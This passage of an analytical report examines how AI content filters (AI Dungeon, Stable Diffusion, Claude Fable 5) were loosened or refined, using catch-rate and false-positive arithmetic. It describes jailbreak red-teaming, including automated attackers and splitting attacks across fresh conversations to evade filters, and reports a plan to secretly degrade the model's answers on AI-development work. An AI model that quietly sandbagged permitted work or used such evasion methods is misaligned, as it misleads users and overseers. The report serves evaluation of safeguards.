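Accounts differ on who acted first. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), a new monitoring system revealed the stories, and OpenAI then asked Latitude to take immediate action. In Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company says it learned of such stories among those players had published and approached OpenAI. OpenAI then banned this content, which Latitude supported, and gave Latitude a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence in general. Latitude believed it might be shut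 down, so it hurriedly built its own.

The pressure for this change came from OpenAI, which supplied the model. No court or regulator forced it, though they did partly force the change to Grok. A supplier can be more effective than a regulator because it can withdraw the model at once. OpenAI also had its own reputation to protect, since its model was writing the stories.

Latitude switched the filter on in late April without telling players. According to Utah Business, a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. In another story by the same player, the game wouldn't let a mother hug her children goodbye. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Vice that these flags were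 errors. They support the view that much loosening corrects mistakes, because a filter that didn't flag "eight-year-old laptop" would still catch as many of the stories it was built to stop.

Some players also posted screenshots of content that the filter should have flagged and hadn't. Nobody seems to have counted either kind of error.

### Why the false positives did so much damage

A false positive in AI Dungeon could have much worse consequences for a player than one lost reply. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. The filter's first version also banned some players automatically. A security researcher who had found a way into the game's data estimated that about a third of its stories were sexually explicit, so many players had something they didn't want a stranger to read. One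 player told Vice that they used the game to deal with their experience of childhood sexual abuse.

Some players were banned for text that the game had written by itself. The game could write forbidden scenes because of its training data. Players discovered unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used to adapt GPT-3 to the game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe material.

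The cost rule from earlier sections, solved for the chance of harm at the threshold, shows what was wrong with this design:

$$p = \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless reply (C = 1, H = 1,000), the filter should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. If wrongly banning a player and having a stranger read their stories is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal (C = 100), the threshold for that response rises to about 9%. An operator should therefore require much stronger evidence to ban than to refuse. If the same flag triggers both, the filter will either refuse too little or ban too many innocent people.

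### How Latitude loosened it

Players retaliated with low ratings in the app stores. Utah Business reported three weeks after the change that the game's Google Play rating had fallen to 2.6 from a high of 4.8. A rival called NovelAI appeared, using an open-source model that OpenAI didn't control, and its chat server gained over 6,000 members within days.

That is better evidence of customers moving to a rival than anything reported about Claude Fable 5. But joining a free chat server isn't the same as switching products, and NovelAI didn't yet have even a test version. Many players were also angrier about the loss of privacy than about blocked replies, so a filter with the same threshold but no human readers might have driven far fewer of them away.

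In August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. Instead of blocking requests that triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would answer them with its own models. Players would get slower replies, but they could keep playing without filters broader than Latitude's own content policies. Latitude also stopped reading private stories that month.

This was a fallback, like the one on Fable 5, but it could prevent less harm. A weaker model probably gives less help with a weapon, but a sexual story about a child is forbidden however well the model writes it. The fallback kept OpenAI's model from writing such stories, but Latitude needed its own filter to stop its own models from writing them. Techdirt quotes nothing from the announcement about how well that filter worked.

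The two companies also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. A fight with a dragon might violate OpenAI's general rules but be acceptable under Latitude's. Sending that request to another model removed a false positive by Latitude's standards, even if OpenAI's classifier had worked as OpenAI intended. For sexual content involving children, where both companies had the same rule, the change could have either refined the filter or weakened it, and it is impossible to tell which without catch rates from before and after.

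In spring 2021, AI Dungeon had no real competitors, according to Utah Business, and Latitude had no obvious replacement for GPT-3. Latitude later changed its main supplier and rebuilt its system so that it no longer depended on any single one. A supplier can impose a filter only while its customer has no alternative, so once other models were good enough, OpenAI's rules mattered to Latitude only if it chose to keep using OpenAI's models.

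### More attempts at each reply

Latitude's current policy is much more permissive about private play. In *How does content moderation work?*, the company promises that nothing a player does in an unpublished single-player story will lead to a flag, suspension or ban. It still limits what the AI can write, specifically to prevent content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Published stories must follow stricter community rules.

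Latitude also reduced false positives without necessarily changing a threshold. The game generates several replies to each input, so if the filter rejects one, the player can get another. Ziegler and colleagues' story generator could tolerate a very strict classifier for the same reason.

Suppose the filter wrongly rejects a harmless reply with probability f and misses a harmful one with probability m. If the game makes up to k attempts, and the filter's errors are independent, then

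$$P(\text{harmless turn blocked}) = f^k, \qquad P(\text{harmful turn let through}) = 1-(1-m)^k$$

The first formula applies when every attempt is harmless and the second when every attempt is harmful. With f at 10%, m at 5% and three attempts, a player with an innocent story has a 0.1% chance of getting no reply, down from 10%. If a player has steered the story so that every attempt is harmful, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 5% to about 14%.

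For most players, this is a very good trade-off. If the model produces forbidden content in one attempt out of five, the chance that the player sees such a reply rises only from 1% to about 1.3%, because the next attempt is usually harmless. The danger is mostly from players who are trying to get forbidden content. Both effects are probably smaller than the formulas suggest, because real attempts at the same reply resemble one another and the filter tends to make the same error on all of them.

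A test that scored replies one at a time would show a catch rate of 95% both before and after Latitude introduced the extra attempts, even though the share of harmful turns that the filter stopped fell to 86%. An operator that uses this method should measure what reaches the player after all the attempts.

### What a company can learn without reading private stories

Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says that players who think the child-safety filter has flagged a story by mistake can now press a button and keep playing. It says the story is then sent anonymously for review to improve the filter. The other help page says that humans never review cases where the AI hits its limits. The policy may have changed between the two pages, or the review may be automatic.

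The button greatly reduces the harm from a false positive, but it also makes the filter depend on the player's honesty. Because disputed flags are a skewed sample, retraining the filter on them alone would probably make it flag less.

Latitude says that players now rarely have issues with its filters. This is good evidence that the filters rarely block acceptable content, but almost no evidence about how much prohibited content they miss. The company can't simply check a random sample of private stories because it promised not to moderate them, and players had strong reasons to demand that promise. It could still run the same invented test cases through the filters before every update to see whether they were catching less, without anyone reading a player's story. Latitude doesn't mention such a test in its help pages.

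### Complaints that made a filter stricter

AI Dungeon also had a Safe Mode, which was on by default and was meant to keep the game's writing suitable for a general audience. Players complained that it sometimes let through content they had asked the game to avoid. Latitude admits in *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* that it hadn't handled this problem well. It replaced Safe Mode with scores from Hive, an outside company that specialises in classifying content.

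A player who has chosen a gentle adventure and gets a graphic assault notices at once and has every reason to complain. The view that maintainers hear mostly about false positives doesn't account for such complaints, because it assumes that the person who receives a harmful answer either wanted it or doesn't notice it. User pressure can therefore make a filter stricter when its misses hurt the user, but it does little to tighten a weapons filter, whose misses hurt strangers.

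Players can now set the filter's strictness. Hive scores each reply, and if the score doesn't meet the player's chosen standard, the game offers a different reply or reports a problem.

| Setting | What the AI may write | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (the default) | No sexual, hateful, violent or triggering content | Anyone |
| Moderate | Some of this content, with limits | Anyone |
| Mature | Mature and violent content without these limits | Players who confirm that they are 18 or over |

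The child-safety filter stays on at every level. This division makes sense because of who is affected by a filter's mistakes. A player who reads a violent scene alone is affected by both misses and wrong blocks, so that player is well placed to weigh one against the other. A single company-wide threshold would be too strict for some players and too loose for others. When the possible harm falls on someone else, the player is affected only by the blocks and would tend to choose a threshold that is too loose.

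A child can claim to be 18, so the age condition on Mature is weak unless Latitude checks ages in some other way. Latitude also says it can adjust the levels as it receives feedback, so someone who has left the game on Safe for years could end up with a looser filter without changing a setting.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its training images

Stable Diffusion had gained users earlier in 2022 perhaps partly because it was less restrictive than OpenAI's DALL·E 2. With version 2.0, its users began to complain about restrictions. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company removed adult content from the training images with a classifier made by LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the collection.

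This filter determined which images the model learned from. It didn't check users' requests, so it wasn't an external filter, and its effects remained in the model's parameters. Maintainers can change an external filter's threshold in minutes, but they have to train the model further to undo a decision about training data. Users could also train it further, because Stability AI published the model for anyone to download. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, reminded critics of this, according to The Decoder.

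Mostaque justified the filter by saying that a model able to produce both pornography and pictures of children was a recipe for disaster. Fortune (2022) reported that he told users the company had to choose which of the two to prevent. Image models can combine things they have learned separately, so a model that has seen very little pornography is less able to produce sexual images of children. Stability AI apparently acted before any scandal occurred.

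Many users called the adult-content filter censorship. A moderator of the online community Unstable Diffusion argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Others noticed that version 2.0 was worse at imitating particular artists or showing celebrities, and some assumed Stability AI had deleted the relevant pictures. Creative Bloq quotes a user who believed most of the high-quality images were gone. Stability AI denied removing artists' work and attributed the change to the way the new version encoded and retrieved data. If the company had only counted complaints, it could have blamed the adult-content filter for a problem caused by a different part of the system.

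One complaint did concern the filter, which had removed so many pictures of people that users had to work harder to get good human figures. On 7 December 2022, Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* that it had listened to its users and made the filter less aggressive. It said the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives.

### How far the threshold moved

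Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, an entry in its catalogue of AI models, suggests that Stability AI greatly loosened its training-data filter between versions 2.0 and 2.1. The filter used LAION's classifier, which scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. For version 2.0, Stability AI used a cutoff of 0.1, which the entry describes as conservative. To make version 2.1, it trained the 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps with the same cutoff, then for 155,000 steps with a cutoff of 0.98, which removed only images the classifier rated almost certain to be unsafe.

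If the scores were accurate probabilities, a cutoff of 0.1 would imply that keeping an unsafe image is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, and a cutoff of 0.98 would imply that losing a harmless image is 49 times as bad as keeping an unsafe one. Stability AI would therefore have changed the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of 441 in a few weeks.

The company may not have thought about it this way, and classifier scores often aren't accurate probabilities. If most images scored very close to 0 or 1, the move from 0.1 to 0.98 would have affected fewer of them than the size of the change implies. Stability AI could have measured how much of the loosening corrected mistakes by labelling a random sample of images that scored between the two cutoffs. The harmless images would be corrected mistakes, and the rest would be harmful images that the filter newly let through. The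 company's announcement gives no such figure.

The announcement's claim about false positives is still believable, since raising the cutoff can't increase them, but it can't increase the catch rate either. Unless every image between the old and new cutoffs was harmless, version 2.1 was trained on some adult images that the earlier setting would have removed. The change was therefore almost certainly not a refinement. It may have been an honest trade, if someone at the company estimated the additional misses and accepted them, or erosion, if nobody did.

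Even the catalogue entry could mislead a hurried reader, because its opening paragraph gives both cutoffs but its section on training data lists only the conservative 0.1.

### What outsiders found a year later

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION's index of about 5.8 billion images, and LAION took its datasets down (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*). Before the report, researchers had thought that image models could produce such material only by combining pornography with innocent pictures of children, the danger Mostaque had described.

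The figure covers the original collection, not what remained after Stability AI's filtering, so it doesn't measure misses for version 2.0 or 2.1. But it shows how hard such misses are to find by spot checks. About 1 image in 1.8 million was suspect (3,200 in 5.8 billion), so someone who looked at 10,000 random images would have had about a 0.6% chance of seeing any. The true number of suspect images could be higher, since the researchers reported only what they found.

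The Stanford report also found that newer versions of Stable Diffusion made it much harder to create harmful content. But an older version from 2022, which Stability AI says it didn't release, was still the most popular model for generating explicit images. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection pointed out that nobody could take the older version back from people who had it on their own computers.

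Users who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the earlier model without turning to a rival company, which limited what either change to the filter could achieve. The strict filter protected against people who used only the new version, and loosening it made little difference to those who already had a more permissive model. The competition argument is unusually strong for downloadable models because their old versions remain available and compete with the new ones.

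Microsoft's catalogue lists version 2.1 as generally available. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies even to people who run its models on their own machines under its licences. But a policy can't block a request, and Stability AI has no filter threshold it could change on those machines.

### The cases side by side

| | AI Dungeon's child-safety filter | AI Dungeon's Safe Mode | Stable Diffusion 2.0's data filter |
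|---|---|---|---|
| What it was meant to block | Sexual content involving children | Content unsuitable for a general audience | Adult images in the training data |
| Main complaints | Wrong flags, bans, staff reading private stories | Unwanted content still appeared | Poor human figures, censorship |
| What changed | Fallback to other models, no bans or staff review for private play | Outside classifier with three levels | Cutoff raised from 0.1 to 0.98 |
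| Company's reason | False positives and privacy | Players had too little control | False positives |
| Published catch rate | None known | None known | None known |
| Latest known position | Filter remains, but players can dispute a flag and continue | Safe is the default, and players who confirm they are adults can choose Mature | Version 2.1 listed in Microsoft's catalogue |

The table covers three filters at two young companies, which are well documented because users protested loudly. A company that ignored similar complaints, or quietly loosened a filter before anyone complained, would have attracted much less attention, so the table can't show how often complaints lead to looser filters. All three cases also mainly concern sexual content. Many paying users want something close to what these filters forbid, so companies may face more pressure to loosen them than they would with a filter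 for biological weapons.

The missing catch rates are a more basic problem than the small number of cases. More histories of this kind would give a better idea of how companies respond to angry users, but they wouldn't show how much harmful content the old filters stopped and the new ones let through.

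## Were Claude Fable 5's filters weakened or made more accurate?

Anthropic has published far more about the filters on Claude Fable 5 than Latitude or Stability AI did about theirs. It announced five changes between June and November 2026, usually with an explanation and often with a figure. But most of the figures are for the drop in how often the filters interrupt people, and interruptions can drop either because a filter flags fewer harmless requests by mistake or because it stops less harm.

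### What evidence would settle the question

Suppose a filter blocks 100,000 requests a month, 100 of them harmful, and an update cuts its wrong blocks from 99,900 to 44,900. Total blocks fall by 55% if the filter still catches all 100 harmful requests, and by 55.05% if it catches only 50. A company would therefore announce the same figure even if its filter now caught only half as many harmful requests.

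To tell whether the filters were weakened or made more accurate, a researcher would need to compare how often both versions catch the same harmful requests, using requests that neither version was trained on. The researcher should also develop some attacks against each version separately to find its particular weaknesses, because a fixed list of old jailbreaks mostly tests whether the developer has blocked those specific attacks.

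The researcher should also run both versions over the same harmless traffic, because the number of blocks can fall without any change to the filter if the users it blocks most often leave, learn to avoid certain subjects or move to a verified-access programme. The researcher needs the rules for both versions too. Somebody outside the company should run the comparison, or at least choose the harmful requests.

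The test also has to be large enough. If the old version catches a share r₁ of n harmful requests and the new version catches a share r₂ of another n, the usual measure of whether the difference could be chance is

$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n} + \dfrac{r_2(1-r_2)}{n}}}$$

Statisticians conventionally want z to be above 1.96 before they call a difference significant. If a filter's catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, its misses double, but with 200 requests per version z is only about 1.9, just short of that threshold. With 1,000 requests per version, z is about 4.3, which leaves little doubt. Better filters need larger tests. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles the misses, but z is only 1.8 even with 1,000 requests per version.

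The formula treats the two sets of requests as separate samples. Giving both versions the same requests usually works better, because it shows which requests they handled differently. If the new version missed 10 of 200 requests that the old one had caught, and caught none that the old one had missed, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 500 tests. A company that keeps its old filter can run this comparison at any time, but an outsider can run it only if they tested the old version before the company replaced it.

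### A deliberately broad start

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters that it called stricter than ideal. They triggered in under 5% of sessions, but Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, so biologists could hardly use the new model for their work. Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was downgraded to a weaker model. By the time its article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter without announcing it, or something else in the conversation may have caused the downgrade.

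Anthropic expected complaints and had already faced some over earlier filters, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Testing gave reasonable evidence that these broad filters caught a lot. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests tried to evade them. People paid to look for jailbreaks spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal one. One outside partner sent single harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

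Anthropic also said at launch that it would narrow the filters as soon as it could. This counts against the idea that it loosened them gradually without noticing. But it also means the company had decided to narrow them before it had much evidence from ordinary use, leaving open only how far and how fast.

### The limits that users weren't meant to see

One of Fable 5's restrictions lasted about a day in its original form. On page 13 of the system card, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives examples such as building the systems that train a model and designing AI chips. Anthropic planned to give users worse answers to these requests without telling them when it did so.

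The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Late on 10 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, and revised the system card the next day.

Anthropic made the limits visible in response to public pressure, but there is no sign that the change let more requests through. Someone who asked for this kind of help got less than Fable 5's best answer both before and after. The change let users see the filter's mistakes. Under the original plan, a student who got a degraded answer would probably have blamed the model or the question. Anthropic would then have received no complaint, and such complaints are the only kind of error report that filters reliably generate.

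Visible filtering also helps the developers most willing to break Anthropic's terms of service, whom Anthropic wanted to avoid helping. They now learn at once when the filter flags a request, and can reword it and try again. Anthropic judged that this was worth accepting to be honest with everyone else, or at least to calm the outcry.

### The suspension in June and the stricter filter in July

On 12 June the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. It had learned of the report mentioned earlier, in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate an attack on one of them. The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,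 and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Claude Fable 5 came back with a new hacking classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It said the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

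The 99% figure shows that Anthropic fixed the problem it set out to fix, but it is poor evidence about other attacks because the company built the classifier around this one. The benefit also looks small by Anthropic's own account. The company argued that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, which weaker models could also do. If so, the July filter blocked more ordinary programming to stop requests that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

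*Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter post about the episode, takes a similar view. It doubts that the fears about Fable 5's hacking abilities were well founded, or that the report's example showed much familiarity with what AI models could already do. The government's caution is easier to defend given what it knew at the time. A technique that gets past a filter in one place may work in others, and Anthropic, Amazon and several agencies took more than two weeks to establish how widely this one worked.

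The July tightening complicates later comparisons. If Anthropic measured a reduction in blocks relative to the July filter, part of that reduction would only reverse the tightening. The system card for Fable 5.1 avoids this problem by comparing the model's false positives with those of Fable 5 "at launch".

### The rules as they stood in July

Soon after the model returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the hacking filter should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four tiers.

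| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
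| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The list is valuable because outsiders can check later versions against it. One entry, which turned out to matter a great deal, shows that in July Anthropic meant to stop Fable 5 from finding, in any kind of code, the very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can identify. The test was how much the model added to tools people already had.

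### August: far fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology filter and reported that fallbacks on biology questions had dropped by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the filter's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, written new training data and retrained the classifier. The change was meant mainly to help doctors, nurses and people asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

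Much of the change must have made the filter more accurate. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries, including many that couldn't help anyone build a weapon. An explanation of a blood test, for example, is harmless whoever reads it, so allowing it doesn't reduce protection.

The catch rate is less likely to have held completely. A filter that blocks nearly everything about biology catches nearly every openly harmful biology question, so narrowing it could lower that rate a lot but barely raise it. A diagram in Anthropic's August post supports this, since it shows the boundary moving into the safety margin, with more benign requests now permitted. Some loss is to be expected unless the retrained classifier became accurate enough to make up for it. It may have, particularly on disguised requests that the old filter hadn't recognised as biology.

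Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. The post gives no catch rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether "generally" means 99% or 90%. Anthropic also warned in the post that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Each carefully described exemption gives these attackers something to imitate, and a team that tested only openly harmful questions wouldn't find out whether the exemptions had made dangerous tasks easier to disguise.

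The August change looks like an honest trade in which most of the newly permitted requests were harmless. It fits that description exactly only if Anthropic measured the additional misses before accepting them, and the company's phrase about verification suggests that it measured something.

### September: a better classifier and a different rule

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. Axios reported that questions about medicine or biology would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. The biology figure almost certainly repeats the August reduction, because the system card says that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Counting it as a second 85% cut would imply that Anthropic had removed about 98% of biology blocks by September.

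For the hacking filter, Anthropic published something close to the comparison described above. It ran the same automated attack eight times each against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attacking model without safeguards posed as a human tester and had 400 calls to get the protected model to complete a criminal task, such as encrypting a victim's files and hiding the key. The attacker received a signal when the filter blocked it and could go back and try another approach. Anthropic found the two versions comparably robust. As noted earlier, Fable 5.1 also blocked less of the same defensive traffic.

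Other results are harder to interpret. Fable 5.1's filter "fully saturated" Anthropic's set of harmful hacking examples, meaning it caught essentially all of them. Such a result can show that the filter's catch rate hasn't collapsed, but it can't show a small decline on harder requests. An automated attacker run by the security firm Gray Swan got no useful information on 100 harmful questions and some on 2 of 100 dual-use ones. By the 3/n rule, a score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3%. A second firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got no output that an attacker could use as a weapon.

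For exploits, malware and other clearly offensive work, the evidence favours the view that the filters became more accurate. But Anthropic changed its rule on searching for vulnerabilities at the same time. The July rule depended on how hard a flaw was to find. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code, the human-readable form of a program, even for flaws that no other public model could find, and blocks the search only in compiled programs.

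Anthropic argues that defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't. It had already pointed out in July that security researchers generally believe finding and reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Both points are sensible, but much important software is open source, and attackers can read that as easily as defenders can.

The system card's results support a better argument, which Anthropic doesn't make explicitly: letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws may have given attackers very little that they lacked, unless it finds flaws that Opus 5 doesn't. Opus 5 was already on sale and already allowed this kind of search. In a test on 228 open-source projects, it found at least a crash in 79.4% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the unfiltered Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was much better at turning flaws into attacks, with the top score on 17 targets compared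 with 4 for Opus 5, but Fable 5.1's filter still blocks that.

This reasoning is somewhat circular, however, because Anthropic measures the danger of an answer against the tools available at the time, and Anthropic itself released Opus 5. Its framework for grading jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that discovered the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but describing it today doesn't help them. This standard is fair for a flaw everybody knows about, but it also lets a company release one model with a looser rule and then argue that the same rule on its next model adds no danger.

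The rule affected how Anthropic counted the results of outside tests. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities in single files of code and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic noted that its current policy permits this. In June, a report of very similar behaviour had led to export controls, and Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop it. The details of the two cases may differ, and Anthropic had thought the June behaviour harmless all along. Still, any comparison of the number of jailbreaks found in June and in September would use counts made under different rules.

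This was a deliberate loosening rather than erosion, as this report defines it, and it came alongside a real improvement in the classifier. Anthropic stated the new rule publicly and gave a reason, so somebody evidently judged it acceptable.

The model behind the filter also changed. With the production filters off and no standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. In longer conversations, it handled some subjects worse than Mythos 5, including biological weapons. Anthropic deliberately graded these tests strictly, and on its own website, where the model gets safety instructions, both versions scored about 99.5% on the single requests. But businesses that build on the API write their own instructions. For them, the model had become slightly more likely to answer harmful requests, a month after the biology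 filter had become much narrower. Rasmussen worried about this situation, in which several overlapping defences each weaken slightly.

### November: another 55%

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its website and in Claude Code and Cowork. Hacking blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic said the new safeguards were as robust as the old ones. If hacking and biology accounted for all the blocks, hacking must have made up about three quarters of them on Fable 5.1.

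Combined with those announced earlier, the reductions would leave biology blocks at about 9% of their original level (15% × 60%) and hacking blocks at about 16% (40% × 40%). These figures are rough because Anthropic may have measured each step from a different baseline and on different traffic.

The filter still produces obvious false positives. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an independent evaluation in which the filter sent a request for a plan to harden an application against attack to Opus 4.8. Under July's tiers, that request would probably have counted as benign. One request is not enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

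Anthropic's claim about robustness is plausible, since it had managed something similar in September. Even if it is true, the same robustness on a stronger model doesn't give the same protection. If a filter catches a share r of harmful requests and each miss causes harm H on average, the expected harm per attempt is

$$(1-r)H$$

If H rises by a fifth and r stays at 95%, expected harm also rises by a fifth. The filter would have to catch about 95.8% to cancel that out.

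There are signs that H rose. Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser filters, on difficult scientific tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agreed with Anthropic that the new model hadn't crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk. He called the improvement modest, but worried that a series of modest improvements might make it hard to notice when something important changed.

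Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The July rule was meant to block such discoveries. The September rule was based on the fact that Opus 5 found about as many flaws as Mythos 5.1. If Fable 5.2 kept that rule, the argument for it was weaker by November.

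### A separate dispute over stored conversations

Businesses also objected to a data retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5. The rule required all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' platforms. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become closely related. Anthropic has since been working with customers to develop what it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

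Keeping conversations for a shorter time, or letting customers hold them, affects monitoring, which happens after filtering. It neither loosens nor tightens the filter itself, but it can still affect protection. Trajectory Labs got some of its results by splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces across fresh conversations. A filter that checks each conversation separately is unlikely to catch this, but someone who can review a month of traffic might spot it. Anthropic gave attacks spread over many requests as one reason for the rule, and said the data would also help it find false positives.

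The earlier model described a team that feels only part of the harm caused by its filter's misses. In that model, stored conversations increase the share of misses the team learns about. Without them, the filter would block the same requests at first, but the team would know less about what the filter had missed.

### What Anthropic published for each change

Everything in the table comes from Anthropic unless another source is listed. The table leaves out the hidden limits because that change concerned what users could see.

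| Change | Catch rate | False positives | Rules | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter hacking filter, 1 July | One known technique blocked in over 99% of cases | More in routine coding, no figure | Detailed tiers, published soon afterwards | CAISI tested the old and new versions, by Anthropic's account |
| New biology filter, 7 August | "Generally" still triggers, no figure | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A description of what is newly allowed | Outside experts commented on the rules, no test reported |
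| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Harmful examples essentially all caught; same automated attack on both versions | Fewer blocks on the same defensive traffic | Bug-finding in source code now allowed | Three firms attacked the filter |
| Fable 5.2, November | Robustness unchanged, as Pogorelec reports | About 55% fewer blocks in early testing, from the same report | Exploits and most biology research still blocked, from the same report | One defensive request still caused a fallback, according to Le Goff |

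The September change has the best evidence, and the August change has the widest gap between the size of the loosening and the evidence that it was safe. The evidence should be stronger for biology, because a miss there could do far more damage than most misses in hacking. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold the biology results, since a list of what a weapons filter misses would help the people it is meant to stop, but a single percentage for each version would reveal much less.

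### Two readings of the same record

Anthropic says it had to choose between a broad filter in June and a precise one weeks or months later. By its account, it chose the broad one so people could use the model for everything the filter didn't block, told them the filter was too strict, and then corrected it as its classifiers improved. The record fits this quite well. The company kept its blocks on exploits, malware and professional biology, kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1's hacking filter, and published enough of its rules for outsiders to notice when they changed.

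Most public critics of the filters thought they were too strict, so they had no reason to ask for catch rates. Any reasons to suspect that the filters were weakened must therefore come from Anthropic's record. The company voluntarily announced three large reductions in blocking, while the only tightening it announced followed a government order. The headline figures all measured what users would gain. Where Anthropic tested for misses, it wrote the policy that defined a miss, and that policy became more permissive in September.

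The imbalance between loosening and tightening is weaker evidence than it seems. A filter that starts far too strict should move mainly in one direction for a while, and four changes are too few to compare with the thousands that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted. The two readings imply different patterns in later changes. If Anthropic is correcting mistakes, it should fix the easy ones first, so later reductions should be smaller or require visibly better classifiers. Instead, hacking blocks fell by roughly 60% in September and by about 60% again ten weeks later. The second cut could mean that many mistakes remained, which is plausible because Fable 5.1's filter was still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It could also mean that Anthropic had begun to reduce the margin that the model's hacking ability had led it to keep in September.

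## Can rules and outside checks protect a filter from its own maintainers?

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic presented the September changes to Fable partly as "addressing the feedback we've received from customers on price, data retention, and safeguards". Most of the people a weapons filter protects send no such feedback. Rules and outside checks can give their interests some weight by stopping users' complaints from leading to a looser filter.

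### A minimum catch rate

The simplest rule is a floor. Maintainers may reduce false positives however they like, as long as the filter still catches a fixed share of harmful requests:

$$\min\ (\text{false-positive rate}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{catch rate} \ge r_{\min}$$

Once the filter is at the floor, the team can no longer respond to user complaints by raising the threshold. It has to make the filter more accurate, by finding better training data or building a better classifier. In the earlier example with two normal curves, a filter with a 95% floor blocks 8.8% of harmless requests. If engineers widen the gap between the curves from three standard deviations to four, the filter can still catch 95% of harmful requests while blocking only 0.9% of harmless ones.

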